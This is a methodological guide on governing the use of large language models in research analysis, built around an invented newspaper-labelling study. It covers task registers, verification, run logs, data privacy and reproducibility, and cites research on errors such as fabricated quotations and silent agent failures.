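# Governing the Use of Language Models in Research Analysis

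## What language models do in a research analysis and what can go wrong

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that takes in text and returns text. Its developers train it on a very large collection of writing, and most people use it through a product such as ChatGPT. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, researchers have used LLMs for a growing share of their analysis, including sorting documents into categories, extracting figures from reports, summarizing long texts and writing code to compute results. Research analysis is LLM-assisted when an LLM produces or changes something that the findings depend on. Polishing the language of a finished paper does not count, because the findings would be the same without it. Governing LLM-assisted analysis means deciding which tasks the model may do and what evidence the team needs before relying on its output.

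The example from here on is an invented study. A team has 20,000 newspaper articles on housing and wants to know how often they oppose new construction, and whether opposition is more common when the proposed scheme is large. A language model labels whether each article opposes new construction, extracts the number of dwellings proposed, summarises the arguments, and writes the code for a regression, the statistical procedure that estimates how opposition varies with the number of dwellings. Two trained coders also label 200 articles by hand for developing the model's instructions, and a random 500 for testing the model.

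### From a prompt to an answer

The prompt is the text given to the model. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) divides it into a system prompt, which sets out the task and the expected form of the answer, and a user prompt, which contains the item to process. In the housing study, the system prompt defines opposition to construction and instructs the model to answer "yes" or "no", and the user prompt is one article. A short program sends the articles one by one through an API, an interface that lets software call the model, and stores the responses.

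The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (Zupic (2026), in *A Human-Centered Workflow for Using Large Language Models in Content Analysis*, puts an English token at about three quarters of a word.) It then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Fang and colleagues present the calculation as an enlarged logistic regression, the usual statistical model for a yes-or-no outcome:

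P(next token = i | text) = exp(wᵢ · h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h)

Here h is a list of numbers the model computes from the text so far, wᵢ is a list of learned weights for token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The model returns "yes" because "yes" is a likely continuation of the instructions and the article, and no term in the formula represents whether "yes" is true. The stored label can be "yes" whether the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are 0.55 and 0.45 or 0.99 and 0.01.

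Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. At higher values the model picks less likely tokens more often, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. Researchers often choose zero for labelling because repeated runs then agree better, but Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that this only hides the uncertainty, since a "yes" with a probability of 0.55 comes out every time. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues note in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* that hardware can still cause differences between runs at temperature zero, and that some models, including GPT-5, no longer let users set the temperature.

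Product names are too imprecise for research. "ChatGPT" can refer to several models, each with its own dated releases. A model version is the exact identifier of one release, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. The model version, prompt, settings and processing rules make up the configuration. Changing any of these may change the label that an article gets.

The researchers decide what "opposes new construction" means and record it in a codebook, the written definitions and rules by which people or models assign labels. Fang and colleagues reproduce a codebook from education research for scoring how specific a student's study goal is. "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0, while a goal that names the Friday session and all five assigned articles scores 2. The housing codebook is harder to write because an article may report angry residents at a planning meeting while the newspaper itself takes no side.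 The researchers need to decide whether such an article counts as opposing construction before anyone labels the full set.

The team compares the model's labels with the reference labels, which are those the two trained coders assign. Reference labels can also be wrong, and Zupic warns that coders often agree less than expected on complex tasks. The team keeps its two hand-labelled sets separate. It will run a draft prompt on the 200 articles, look at the disagreements, reword the prompt and try again, perhaps many times. The final prompt will suit those 200 articles better than the rest, so agreement on them will overstate the model's quality. The 500 articles are a held-out sample, meaning randomly drawn items with reference labels that the team did not use to develop the prompt.

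### One article on its way to a finding

In one article from the invented set, a local newspaper reports that a developer has cut its plan for a former bus depot from 240 flats to 180. Two residents object, a housing charity speaks in favour, and the newspaper takes no side.

Errors can enter before the model receives the text. Old newspapers often reach researchers as scans, and the software that converts the scans to text may misread 180 as 130. Models can also process only a limited amount of text at once, called the context window. A program that shortens a long document to fit may cut a sentence that gives a revised figure.

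Even if the text arrives intact, "yes" and "no" are both defensible when the codebook has no rule about quoted objectors, and the two coders may well disagree too. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) attributes part of the error in interpretive labelling to this kind of ambiguity in the concept rather than to technical limits of the model. A better model will not resolve the ambiguity, so the team has to write the missing rule.

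Configuration choices can also change the results, and the evidence on which ones matter most is mixed. Messing cites work in which formatting choices alone produced a 76-point spread in accuracy. In Messing's own analysis of safety ratings, however, prompt wording contributed less than 0.5% of the variance in the average rating, while the choice of rating models contributed 43.8%. A team therefore has to test its choices on its own material to find out which ones matter.

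Suppose the housing codebook counts only the newspaper's own position, and the model returns "yes" and 240. Both answers are wrong but correctly formatted. A script then writes them into a table. Scripts also introduce errors, especially with missing values. An article that gives no figure may enter the table as zero dwellings, which the regression will treat as a very small scheme.

From this point the article is one row among 20,000, and the regression does not use its text. The damage depends on where the other errors are. False "yes" labels spread evenly over small and large schemes would inflate the overall share of opposition and make any difference between the two harder to detect. But reports on large schemes may well quote more objectors, and the false labels would then be concentrated in those reports. Suppose a model labels 95% of 1,000 articles correctly, and half the articles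 are about large schemes. If all 50 errors are false "yes" labels on large schemes, measured opposition to large schemes will be ten percentage points too high, and the team may report a link that does not exist. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) makes the general point that 95% accuracy offers no protection when the errors are systematically related to the variables under study. Messing cites a re-evaluation in which 31% of the hypotheses tested with model labels led to incorrect conclusions.

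### Four output classes, and why proofreading misses their errors

*TaMPERing with Large Language Models* (Overton, Robison and Sheneman, 2025) separates predefined outputs, such as a label from a fixed list, from open-ended ones, such as a summary, and argues that the two need different evaluation. A finer division is more useful to a team that has to design checks. An output class is a kind of model output that fails in its own way and needs its own test. The housing study has four: labels, extracted facts, summaries and themes, and code with its results. Ordinary proofreading, where a person corrects whatever looks wrong, does little to catch errors in any of them.

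When a language model fills a column with 20,000 "yes" or "no" labels, nobody can find the false ones by reading down the column. Measuring the error rate requires comparing the model's labels with reference labels.

An extracted fact can be checked against its source, but an error can look plausible. A reader who sees "240 flats" without the article has no reason to question the number. Someone has to go back to the passage, or a model could be asked to do it. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) reports a test in which researchers planted errors in data extracted for a literature review and asked a model to check it. The model approved nine of ten false publication dates, missed all 40 cells whose contents the researchers had swapped between rows or columns, and accepted three of four random snippets of text, twice citing page numbers as their origin. This was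 one review with ten sources, and current models may do better, but the false page references are a reason to open the page before accepting a citation.

Summaries fail most often by leaving things out. If the summary of the bus-depot article gives the residents' objections but drops the charity, every sentence in it is still true. Nirujan (2026), in *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries*, looked at 80 summaries of software bug reports and found missing information in about 47.9% and fabricated content in 12.3%. (Neither figure is a whole number out of 80, so the study may have counted sections of the summaries.) The sample is small and bug reports are very different from newspaper articles, but omission was almost four times as common as fabrication. A careful reader might notice an odd invented sentence, but an omission leaves nothing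 on the page to correct. Themes are even harder to check, because the model combines many documents into a few general claims that no single passage can confirm or refute. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, call this use synthesis.

Bad code often runs without crashing. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (Nixon, Wright and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that can run on consumer hardware on 20 data-preparation tasks from a British cohort study. The weakest model that produced valid output wrote a script that coded a set of missing incomes as 1 instead of −1. The script ran without warnings, and the variables looked well formed. In a regression of income at age 32 on economic activity at 19, the coefficient for being in paid work changed from −£38.64 to £10.60. A difference in income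 by ethnicity grew from about £54, with a confidence interval that included zero, to £165, with an interval that excluded zero. Such errors are avoidable, since the best model's data reproduced all six regression coefficients exactly, but only a cell-by-cell comparison with correct data revealed them.

The problem extends to agents, which are language models that plan several steps and carry them out with tools, without a new instruction for each. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, examined 580 runs in which a data-analysis agent scored zero on its task. In 405 of them, or 69.8%, the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong result and reported no failure. One task called for two top-five rankings side by side. The agent joined them without specifying which rows matched, and produced a tidy table of 25 rows instead of five. Yan and colleagues were promoting their own tool, and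 the 69.8% covers only failed runs; the share of all 1,054 tasks is about 38%.

Readers tend to make matters worse by trusting the output too much. According to UC Irvine's (2025) announcement of *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), people generally overestimate the accuracy of model outputs. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) connects this problem with fluency, since people may mistake plausible text for reliable knowledge. Proofreading may not catch the errors, because it largely checks fluency and model output is usually fluent.

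### Reporting, accepting and deciding

Judging by two prominent documents, a team looking for rules will mostly find advice on what to report. Feuerriegel and colleagues offer GUIDE-LLM, their checklist for behavioural science, to promote transparency and expressly do not prescribe modelling choices, while Baltes and colleagues say their software engineering guidelines focus on what to report and how. Both cover human validation, but a team could complete every item of GUIDE-LLM without having said how many wrong labels would be too many or who had the authority to discard them. Advice on when to accept a model's labels is less common, though Fang and colleagues tell researchers to set a target level of agreement before annotation begins and to derive it from what the study needs.

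Five controls cover both the reporting and the deciding. The first is scope. A task register lists what the model may do, under what conditions, and what it may not do, which should stop the team from giving the model a job whose output nobody can check. The second is records, which the team needs because a test result holds only for the configuration tested. A run log stores the input, configuration, time and raw output of every call, so the team can see if the model version changed halfway through the 20,000 articles and can trace the figure of 240 to the call that produced it. The third is a verification gate, a check that each output class on the register must pass, with an acceptance threshold that the team fixes in advance. The gate catches output that is wrong too often, but single errors will still get through. The team corrects those with the fourth control, the override, which is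 a recorded human decision that replaces a model output and that no model or script may reverse. If a script could reverse it, the next run could replace a coder's 180 with the model's 240. The fifth is disclosure. The team reports the register, the configuration, the gate results and the overrides in the methods section, where outside readers may catch what the team missed.

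## Deciding which tasks the model may do

The team writes its task register as a table before anyone sends data to a model. Each entry lists the task, its input data, its output class, the degree of automation, the consequence of an error, the required check and the person responsible.

The degree of automation is the easiest of these to leave vague. "A human was in the loop" can mean that someone approved every label or that someone glanced at twenty. Researchers following *GUIDE-LLM*, the reporting checklist for behavioural science, state whether a person reviewed, edited or approved each output or whether the outputs were used unsupervised, and who did the supervising. It is better to settle this before the study starts. In the invented housing study, reading all 20,000 articles at two minutes each would take about 667 hours, so nobody will approve every label. The register should state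 that the model labels every article and that people test a sample.

### Sorting the tasks

The team sorts its tasks into those the model may do, those it may do with conditions, and those reserved for people. To sort a task, the team asks whether it can check the model's output, whether a finding depends on that output, and whether the data may leave the institution.

If no finding depends on the output, the task goes into the permitted group, and somebody reads the output before using it. A finding can depend on the output indirectly, though. Suppose the team uses model summaries only to choose which articles to read first. If the readers never reach the bottom of the list, the summaries have affected which articles inform the findings.

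If a finding depends on the model's output, the team needs a way to check that output with the people and time it has. The model may do the task if its output passes the check. Without a feasible check, people do the task. If the data may not leave the institution, the team cannot use a model on another company's computers, but it may still be able to run one on its own computers.

Some tasks stay with people even if a model might do them well. *Organizational Governance for AI-Assisted Analysis*, a chapter of an online book on policy and health analytics, uses a similar three-way division and puts expert approval and policy decisions beyond delegation, because someone has to answer for them. In the housing study this applies to the codebook and to the decision to accept the model's labels. The team's register might look like this:

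| Group | Task | Input data | Output class | Degree of automation | Consequence of an error | Required check | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Draft letters asking newspapers for archive access | Contact details of the newspapers | None (not analysis) | Model drafts, a person edits | An awkward letter | Read before sending | Any team member |
| Permitted with conditions | Label whether an article opposes new construction | 20,000 articles | Labels | Model labels all articles, people test a sample | Wrong share of opposition, or a false link with scheme size | Compare with the reference labels of the 500 held-out articles, for large and small schemes separately | First coder |
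| Permitted with conditions | Extract the number of dwellings | 20,000 articles | Extracted facts | Model extracts all figures, people test a sample | A scheme enters the regression at the wrong size | Find the figure in the article | Second coder |
| Permitted with conditions | Summarise the arguments in each article | 20,000 articles | Summaries and themes | Model summarises all articles, people test a sample and every summary the paper cites | One side of a dispute disappears | Read the whole article and look for omissions | Project lead |
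| Permitted with conditions | Group the arguments into themes | Summaries and articles | Summaries and themes | Model proposes, people accept, merge or reject each theme | The paper describes a debate that did not take place | Trace each theme to articles and search for counterexamples | Project lead |
| Permitted with conditions | Write the regression code | Table of labels and dwelling numbers | Code with its results | Model drafts, a person reads and runs it | A wrong coefficient in the paper | Run it on made-up data with a known answer | Statistician |
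| Reserved for people | Write the codebook | The 200 development articles | None | People only | Every label measures the wrong thing | Both coders apply it separately and compare | Project lead |
| Reserved for people | Accept or reject model output and interpret the results | Test results and regression output | None | People only | The team publishes a claim it cannot defend | All authors review the decision | Project lead |

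The articles are public, but the team still has to check whether its licence for the newspaper archive allows sending copies to an outside company.

### Two frameworks for grading a task

Five of the eight entries are in the middle group, although labelling an article and building a theme are very different tasks. Two published frameworks grade such tasks more finely.

Sanaei and Rajabzadeh (2025), in *Depth and Autonomy*, an early conference draft, score social science uses of language models on two scales. Depth is the amount of interpretation in the task. Autonomy is the extent to which the model, and not a person, makes the decisions that matter. Six items measure depth. Each score is rescaled to run from 0 to 1,

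scaled score = (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

and the average of the six is the depth of the task. Here are plausible scores for two of the housing tasks:

| Depth item (range) | Labels: score | Labels: scaled | Themes: score | Themes: scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature of the task, from extraction to deep interpretation (1–5) | 3 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Ambiguous language (0–2) | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
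| Knowledge from outside the prompt (0–3) | 1 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Reasoning (0–4) | 2 | 0.50 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Categories fixed in advance or emerging from the data (1–3) | 1 | 0.00 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Unit of analysis, from a word to many documents (1–5) | 4 | 0.75 | 5 | 1.00 |
| **Average** | | **0.43** | | **0.82** |

The autonomy scale rests mainly on three items, each scored from 0 to 3: how far people have broken the task into steps, how closely they supervise it, and how often they go back and refine it. High scores mean low autonomy, so they have to be reversed. If the housing team asked for three themes with quotations and read the answer at the end, it would score 1, 0 and 0, which gives an autonomy of 0.89. With fixed steps, approval at every step and several rounds of revision, it would score 3, 3 and 2, and autonomy would fall to 0.11, even though the research question would be just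 as deep.

Sanaei and Rajabzadeh mainly advise letting depth rise when the question calls for it, but keeping autonomy low by splitting the work. The model could first extract arguments with quotations, then propose groups, then apply the approved groups to all the articles, with a person checking the result before each new step. Their evidence for splitting is thin. They had a model look for elements of constitutional government in a seventh-century letter, once in a single call and twice in stages. All three versions reached the same broad conclusion, but the staged ones gave more detail and were easier to trace. The two staged versions scored all 17 elements within two points of each other on a ten-point scale, which suggests stability but does not show that either was right.

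Their other experiment is more useful to someone writing a register. They asked GPT-5 for evidence that the same letter advocates a two-chamber parliament, which it does not. Asked for one to ten pieces of evidence, the model supplied an average of 7.36 over 50 runs. Allowing zero pieces lowered the average only to 5.26. When the prompt also said the model could answer that there was no evidence, it returned none in 49 of 50 runs when asked for one to ten pieces, and in all 50 when asked for zero to ten. Giving a model little autonomy should therefore not mean forcing it to answer. The entry for extracting dwelling numbers needs "not stated" as a permitted output, or the model may supply a number when the article gives none.

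People should do the scoring. When Sanaei and Rajabzadeh had models apply their items to published studies, all the runs sometimes gave the same wrong answer, such as classifying a task that sorted tweets into fixed categories as information extraction.

In *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, written for life scientists, Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026) start with the model's output, asking whether anyone can verify it independently, whether the researcher knows enough to recognise an error, and what happens if it is wrong. Low-stakes output within the researcher's expertise needs a spot check. Output that is high-stakes or intended for publication needs systematic verification. Output outside the researcher's expertise needs checking by an outside expert, however reasonable it looks. Since findings are normally intended for publication, nearly every conditional entry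 in a register will need at least systematic verification. Sharpton and colleagues tested 24 accompanying prompts on six models, but they call this an internal check, not a benchmark, so the rule itself is supported by argument rather than test results.

For the housing themes, Sanaei and Rajabzadeh would have the team reorganise the job, with approval at each step. Sharpton and colleagues would require a systematic check of the themes because the team plans to publish them, and an outside reviewer if nobody on the team knows planning policy. For the labels, Sanaei and Rajabzadeh would want a detailed codebook and regular checkpoints, while Sharpton and colleagues' rule leads to a systematic comparison with the reference labels.

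The gap is widest for the regression code. The depth items describe how texts are read, so they are of little use here. Sharpton and colleagues regard code as the most favourable research use because people can test it, but they want a statistician to look at any analysis central to the conclusions. A team can use the depth and autonomy scores to fill in the automation column, and the risk framework to fill in the required check.

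### When there may be no single correct reading

Both frameworks allow a model in interpretive work as long as people supervise it, but many qualitative researchers would not allow it at all. Jowsey, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*, argue on behalf of 419 researchers from 32 countries that generative AI does not belong in reflexive approaches. Two of the lead signatories, Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, developed the best known of these approaches, reflexive thematic analysis. In it, the researcher reads the material closely, builds themes from it and treats their own perspective as a resource. A researcher who rents privately and one who owns their home might draw different themes from the same interview about a new housing estate without either being wrong.

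Karhu, Smolander and Kasurinen (2026), in *To Vibe Research or Not to Vibe Research?*, summarise the statement's reasons. The first is that a model produces text by statistics, so it cannot make meaning or be reflexive. The second is that qualitative research is a human practice, carried out by people to understand people. The third is that the large AI companies damage the environment and exploit workers in the Global South. This last reason is not specific to reflexive analysis, so a team that accepts it also has a reason not to use a model to label 20,000 newspaper articles.

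Critics of the statement object on different grounds. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, fear that outright rejection will close off new methods. Greenhalgh (2026), in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the core concerns but does not think they justify a categorical ban, and wants to separate analysis led by AI from analysis led by people. *Should generative AI be used in reflexive qualitative research?* objects to treating generative AI as one method, because the term covers many models, including open ones that researchers can configure. Openness may address worries about secretive companies, but it does not show that a model can make meaning.

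De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, wants to replace the question of principle with the practical question of whether the results are close enough to a human analyst's. He re-examines a test in which Jowsey and colleagues gave interview data to Microsoft's Copilot. On one dataset, Copilot fabricated seven of its eight quotations. De Paoli blames the test's design, because the researchers supplied all the interviews at once and asked for every phase of the analysis in a single prompt. He may well be right, but a better design would only bring the output closer to the human analysis, and the signatories do not accept closeness as the standard.

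The same difficulty affects the strongest-looking figure in the debate, a study's finding that AI reached 96% agreement with expert analysts on students' reasoning in 371 classroom transcripts. *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason* (Goh, 2026) cites the study, and Goh runs a company that sells AI for qualitative research. If a codebook fixes the right label for each passage, a trained coder's label is a reasonable guide to it, and a model that matches the coder 96% of the time is probably right most of the time. But when a passage has several defensible readings, high agreement shows only that the model usually reproduced one group's reading. Low agreement wouldn't show that the model was wrong either, because it might have found another defensible reading.

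Agreement counts as accuracy only if a correct reading exists, and the signatories deny that one does. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Nguyen-Trung & Friese (2026)*, quotes Braun and Clarke rejecting the idea that coding can ever be accurate. Baltes and colleagues note that, from an interpretivist view, comparing one analyst's work with another's cannot measure its quality, whether the analysts are people or machines. Reflexive researchers also apply this view to their own work. *To Police or to Guide* (2026), an interview study of university teachers' AI policies, documents its three researchers' process and positions instead of reporting how often they agreed.

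Goh's better evidence is a case where the AI and the analysts disagreed. The AI accepted a student's personal anecdote as evidence for an argument, while the analysts had dismissed it, and the difference made them reconsider what counts as reasoning. Goh writes that the analysts had been wrong, which again assumes a correct answer, but the example doesn't depend on that assumption. It supports using a model to provoke thought while the analysts still decide what the text means. Some errors, such as fabricated quotations, are failures even when an interview allows many readings.

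The housing labels largely avoid the dispute because the team defines opposition in its codebook. Karhu and colleagues call research that aims at objectivity and consensus "small-q" and think models can be useful for it. They advise against using models for "Big Q" analysis, which treats subjectivity as a resource, unless the researcher is an expert in both qualitative methods and generative AI and knows the philosophy of science well.

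If the housing team later added interviews with residents and analysed them reflexively, coding and theme-building would belong in the reserved group, because reflexive analysis has no test of accuracy that the model could pass. A team closer to Greenhalgh's position could write a conditional entry based on *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), a study of the AI tools developers want. In that study, models looked for patterns across a large body of text, while the researchers kept authority over what the patterns meant. The required check would be a documented human decision at every stage. The team should not offer an agreement score as proof that the interpretation is correct.

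### Confidential and personal data

The interviews would raise a second problem, because residents may give their names, addresses and opinions of their neighbours. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, so using one sends the text to a private company, which may keep it indefinitely. *GUIDE-LLM* warns that some providers may log or inspect prompts even when they do not train on them. As an example of a stricter rule, it cites MIMIC, a collection of hospital data that researchers may use with OpenAI's models only under a zero-retention setting, in which the provider does not store the input.

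Before sending data to a model provider, the team has to find out what the provider stores, for how long and in which country. An interview recorded in the EU may end up on a server in the United States, where privacy law is different. A resident who agreed to talk to university researchers may not have agreed to let an AI company process the transcript. *GUIDE-LLM* has researchers report whether participants explicitly consented to analysis with a language model. Removing names helps, but a baker can still be identified if the transcript mentions the only bakery beside the old bus depot.

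A local model runs on computers that the institution controls, so the text need not leave them. De Paoli cites a study that processed sensitive data locally with Meta's Llama model to comply with data protection rules. The team gives up some convenience and perhaps some quality. The test by Nixon and colleagues showed that local models also differ widely in quality, so the housing team would have to test its local model separately, even if a hosted one had already passed on the newspaper articles. The team would also have to protect the stored prompts and outputs, which contain the same personal details as the transcripts.

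If neither the consent form nor the ethics approval covers a hosted model, and the team cannot run an adequate local one, people do the work. The person who makes that decision should preferably know the institution's data rules, and the register should name them.

### Fixing the configuration and changing the scope

Once an entry permits a task, the team has to choose a configuration for it in a pilot on the 200 development articles. The pilot has to end before the team compares any model label with the reference labels of the 500 held-out articles. Otherwise the team could keep adjusting the configuration until the model's labels looked good against the reference labels, or until the regression gave a welcome result, which is a form of selective reporting.

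At the end of the pilot, the team preregisters its choice by depositing a dated plan that it cannot change without leaving a trace. The plan gives the full configuration, including how the script handles a reply that is neither "yes" nor "no", as well as the acceptance threshold, the planned regression and what the team will do if the labels fail. *GUIDE-LLM* has researchers describe how they refined their prompts and whether they specified the changes in advance or made them in response to interim outputs. The team should therefore record how many prompts it tried and how it chose between them. A provider may withdraw a hosted model during the project, so the plan should name a replacement and commit the team to testing it before use.

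Themes are harder to preregister because they emerge from the material. The team can still set the procedure in advance by specifying which articles the model receives, what it may propose, and who accepts or rejects the proposals.

The team should treat later changes to configuration and scope differently. A new prompt or model version for an approved task changes the configuration. It needs a dated amendment and a new test, but the register entry can stay as it is. A new task, data source or degree of automation changes the scope and needs a new entry. Scope often grows through small requests. For example, someone might suggest that the model already reading the articles could also label whether the objectors are homeowners. That is a new label with its own definition and errors, and adding it to the existing prompt may change the answers to the original question.

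The person who wants the change should draft the entry and answer the three sorting questions. Someone else on the team then approves or refuses the change and records the date and the reason. If the team approves the homeowner label, it writes the codebook rule, runs a pilot, amends the preregistration and tests the label before using it. The team also states whether anyone had seen the results before the idea came up, because a label added after that is exploratory.

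### Keeping the controls in proportion

A team of two or three can do all this without a committee. The register for the housing study fits on a page, and tasks with the same data, check and risk can share an entry. One person may hold several roles, as long as someone else does the final check on the most important output. In a two-person team, each can check what the other has run. A researcher working alone could ask a colleague to spend an afternoon reviewing the regression code and leave the letters to newspapers unreviewed.

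Sharpton and colleagues consider it neither practical nor necessary to log every interaction with a model. This is sensible for chats in which a researcher tidies a letter or looks for a better word. The team still needs a run log for the 20,000 labelling calls, but the script can save it automatically. The human labelling takes more work. A team that cannot label a test sample for every task should give the model fewer tasks. The housing team, for example, could drop the themes and still answer its question about opposition and scheme size.

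## Recording model versions, prompts and runs

The team has to set up its run log before the first model call, because it cannot reconstruct most of the details afterwards. A provider may change the system behind a model without telling anyone, and a "yes" in a spreadsheet doesn't show which version produced it.

### One call in the run log

This is the entry for the labelling call on the bus-depot article in the housing study. The study, model name and codes are all invented.

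| Field | Entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | example-model-2026-02-10 | Which release produced this label? |
| Access route | The developer's own API, European servers | Whose computers ran the model, and where did the text go? |
| Settings the team chose | Temperature 0, seed 4127, at most 5 tokens of output | What did the team ask for? |
| Defaults | Top-p 1.0 | What applied without the team asking for it? |
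| System prompt | Prompt 7, full text | Which instructions and codebook wording did the model receive? |
| User prompt | Full text of the article as sent | Did scanning or shortening damage the article? |
| Input hash | 9f2c…e41b (64 characters in full) | Is the stored text exactly what the script sent? |
| Time | 4 March 2026, 14:07:31 UTC | Did the call come before or after a known change in the service? |
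| Backend fingerprint | fp_31c7 | Did the provider change its system between two calls? |
| Raw output | "Yes." | What came back before any script altered it? |
| Parsed output | yes | What went into the table of results? |
| Error status | Succeeded at first attempt, parsed | Is this a real answer or the product of a failure? |

The label is wrong because the newspaper itself takes no side. The log doesn't reveal the error, but once a coder finds it, the team can look up the call and see that the model had the whole article and the right prompt, which rules out a fault in the script.

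The script should store the model version that the API returns, which may differ from the name it requested. OpenAI offers several models with "latest" in their names, and Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, warn that these update silently. Some models have no fixed version to request. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, generated disaster reports with two DeepSeek models that had no dated identifier, so Kumar recorded when the calls ran (30 and 31 August 2026) and when DeepSeek had last updated each model (13 August and 31 July). With these dates, a reader can at least work out which release was behind each name.

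How a model is accessed matters even if it is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. The same model has performed differently at different providers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) links this to differences in providers' prompt formatting, software, and quantization, which stores the parameters less precisely to save memory.

The log should include default settings because the provider can change them. Top-p, for example, restricts the model to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a given total, and a value of 1.0 means no restriction. The seed is a starting number for the random draws the model makes at temperatures above zero.

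The error status keeps unusable replies from being counted as verdicts. If the model replies with a paragraph instead of "yes" or "no", a carelessly written script may record "no". Kumar used four models to judge whether reports contained 15 kinds of information, and one of them returned no usable verdict in 159 of 2,370 cases. For the category covering a report's date and issuer, that model's verdict was missing for 28 of 56 reports by humanitarian organisations but only 3 of 102 machine-written ones. Counting missing verdicts as "absent" would have made the human reports look much worse than they were.

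### What the guidelines require

Baltes and 21 colleagues have published the most detailed rules on recording model versions, prompts and runs. Their software engineering guidelines, last revised in June 2026, separate what researchers must do from what they should do.

| Record | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Versions and settings | Exact model name and version, settings the researchers configured, and date of the study, all in the paper | Default settings, fingerprints or checksums, size of the context window, reasons for choosing the model |
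| Prompts | All prompts as supplementary material, with examples in the paper, and a statement of which prompt went with which model version | How the researchers developed the prompts, their exact formatting, and how they compared alternatives |
| Session traces | Removal of personal details from anything shared, and an admission of whatever a commercial tool hides | Full prompts and responses as supplementary material |

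A session trace records a model's inputs and outputs during a period of use. An agent's trace also includes the tools it called. Studies of how people use language models must share the full transcripts unless these would identify participants or reveal confidential information. If confidentiality prevents a team from publishing its prompts, Baltes and colleagues accept summaries and examples.

An example statement in the guidelines names a GPT-4 version accessed through Microsoft Azure, with its temperature, top-p, output limit, seed, date and fingerprint. For a model run on the team's own computer, the guidelines suggest giving a checksum, a short code computed from the model file. Someone with suitable hardware can then download that exact file and run it with one command. A fingerprint from a hosted service is much less useful because it only shows that something has changed, and nobody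 can ask the provider to restore the system behind an earlier fingerprint.

The rule on keeping raw outputs is the weakest, although they are the hardest record to replace. Once a model no longer exists, another team cannot regenerate its answers, even with the published prompt. Baltes and colleagues list archiving raw outputs among the measures against variation between runs, but a team labelling thousands of texts should treat it as a requirement.

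They also advise reviewers to request a minor revision in most cases where a version or setting is missing. That is reasonable if the authors have the information and forgot to include it, but a revision can't recover details they never recorded.

### Eighteen papers that nobody could fully reproduce

As evidence of the problem, Baltes and colleagues cite *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025). Florian Angermeir worked on both the study and the guidelines. The study examined 85 papers from two software engineering conferences held in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI models. Eighteen of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data, but only five were complete enough to run. Angermeir and colleagues reran each of the five up to 30 times, or until they had spent about $500 on it. They partly reproduced two and failed to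 reproduce the other three.

The largest gap between the reported and rerun results was in a study of translating code between programming languages. The study reported that 79.9% of translations from Python succeeded, but in 15 reruns the 95% interval was 45.6% to 55.3%. The paper had named the model only as GPT-4, so Angermeir and colleagues had to pick a dated version. Without a run log, nobody can tell whether the gap came from a different model version, a later change to the service, or a difference in the software around the model.

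Better version records would not have made all 18 papers reproducible. Ten of them did not specify the dated model version in their code, but many failed for reasons that are not specific to language models, such as missing scripts or unspecified versions of software libraries. Angermeir and colleagues found no sign that papers with an exact model version were easier to reproduce, though five runnable studies are far too few to settle that. The one obstacle specific to commercial language models was the retirement of models, which affected at least four of the studies. A log cannot make a retired model available again, but someone with the stored outputs can still repeat every later step of the analysis.

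### Why identical settings can give different answers

Even if the housing team still has its model and resends the bus-depot article with the same prompt, seed and temperature of zero, it may get a different answer. The difference starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

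A language model performs a huge number of such additions for each token. A provider's server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size can affect the order of the additions. The answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) both take this explanation from a 2025 analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab. Older explanations combined rounding with unpredictable timing inside the processor. Under the newer explanation, the same batch may give the same result every time, but the user cannot choose the batch.

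Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested how hardware and batch size affect a model's output. They ran four small open-weight models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. In one case, the probabilities of the next token were 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have" on one setup, but 46.64% and 46.65% on another. The most probable token changed from "know" to "have", so the two answers diverged from that word on.

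Results vary most when the model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across 12 setups. For the two models that did not reason at length, the standard deviation was below 2 points. When Yuan and colleagues switched the calculations from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers, which have more digits, the variation almost disappeared.

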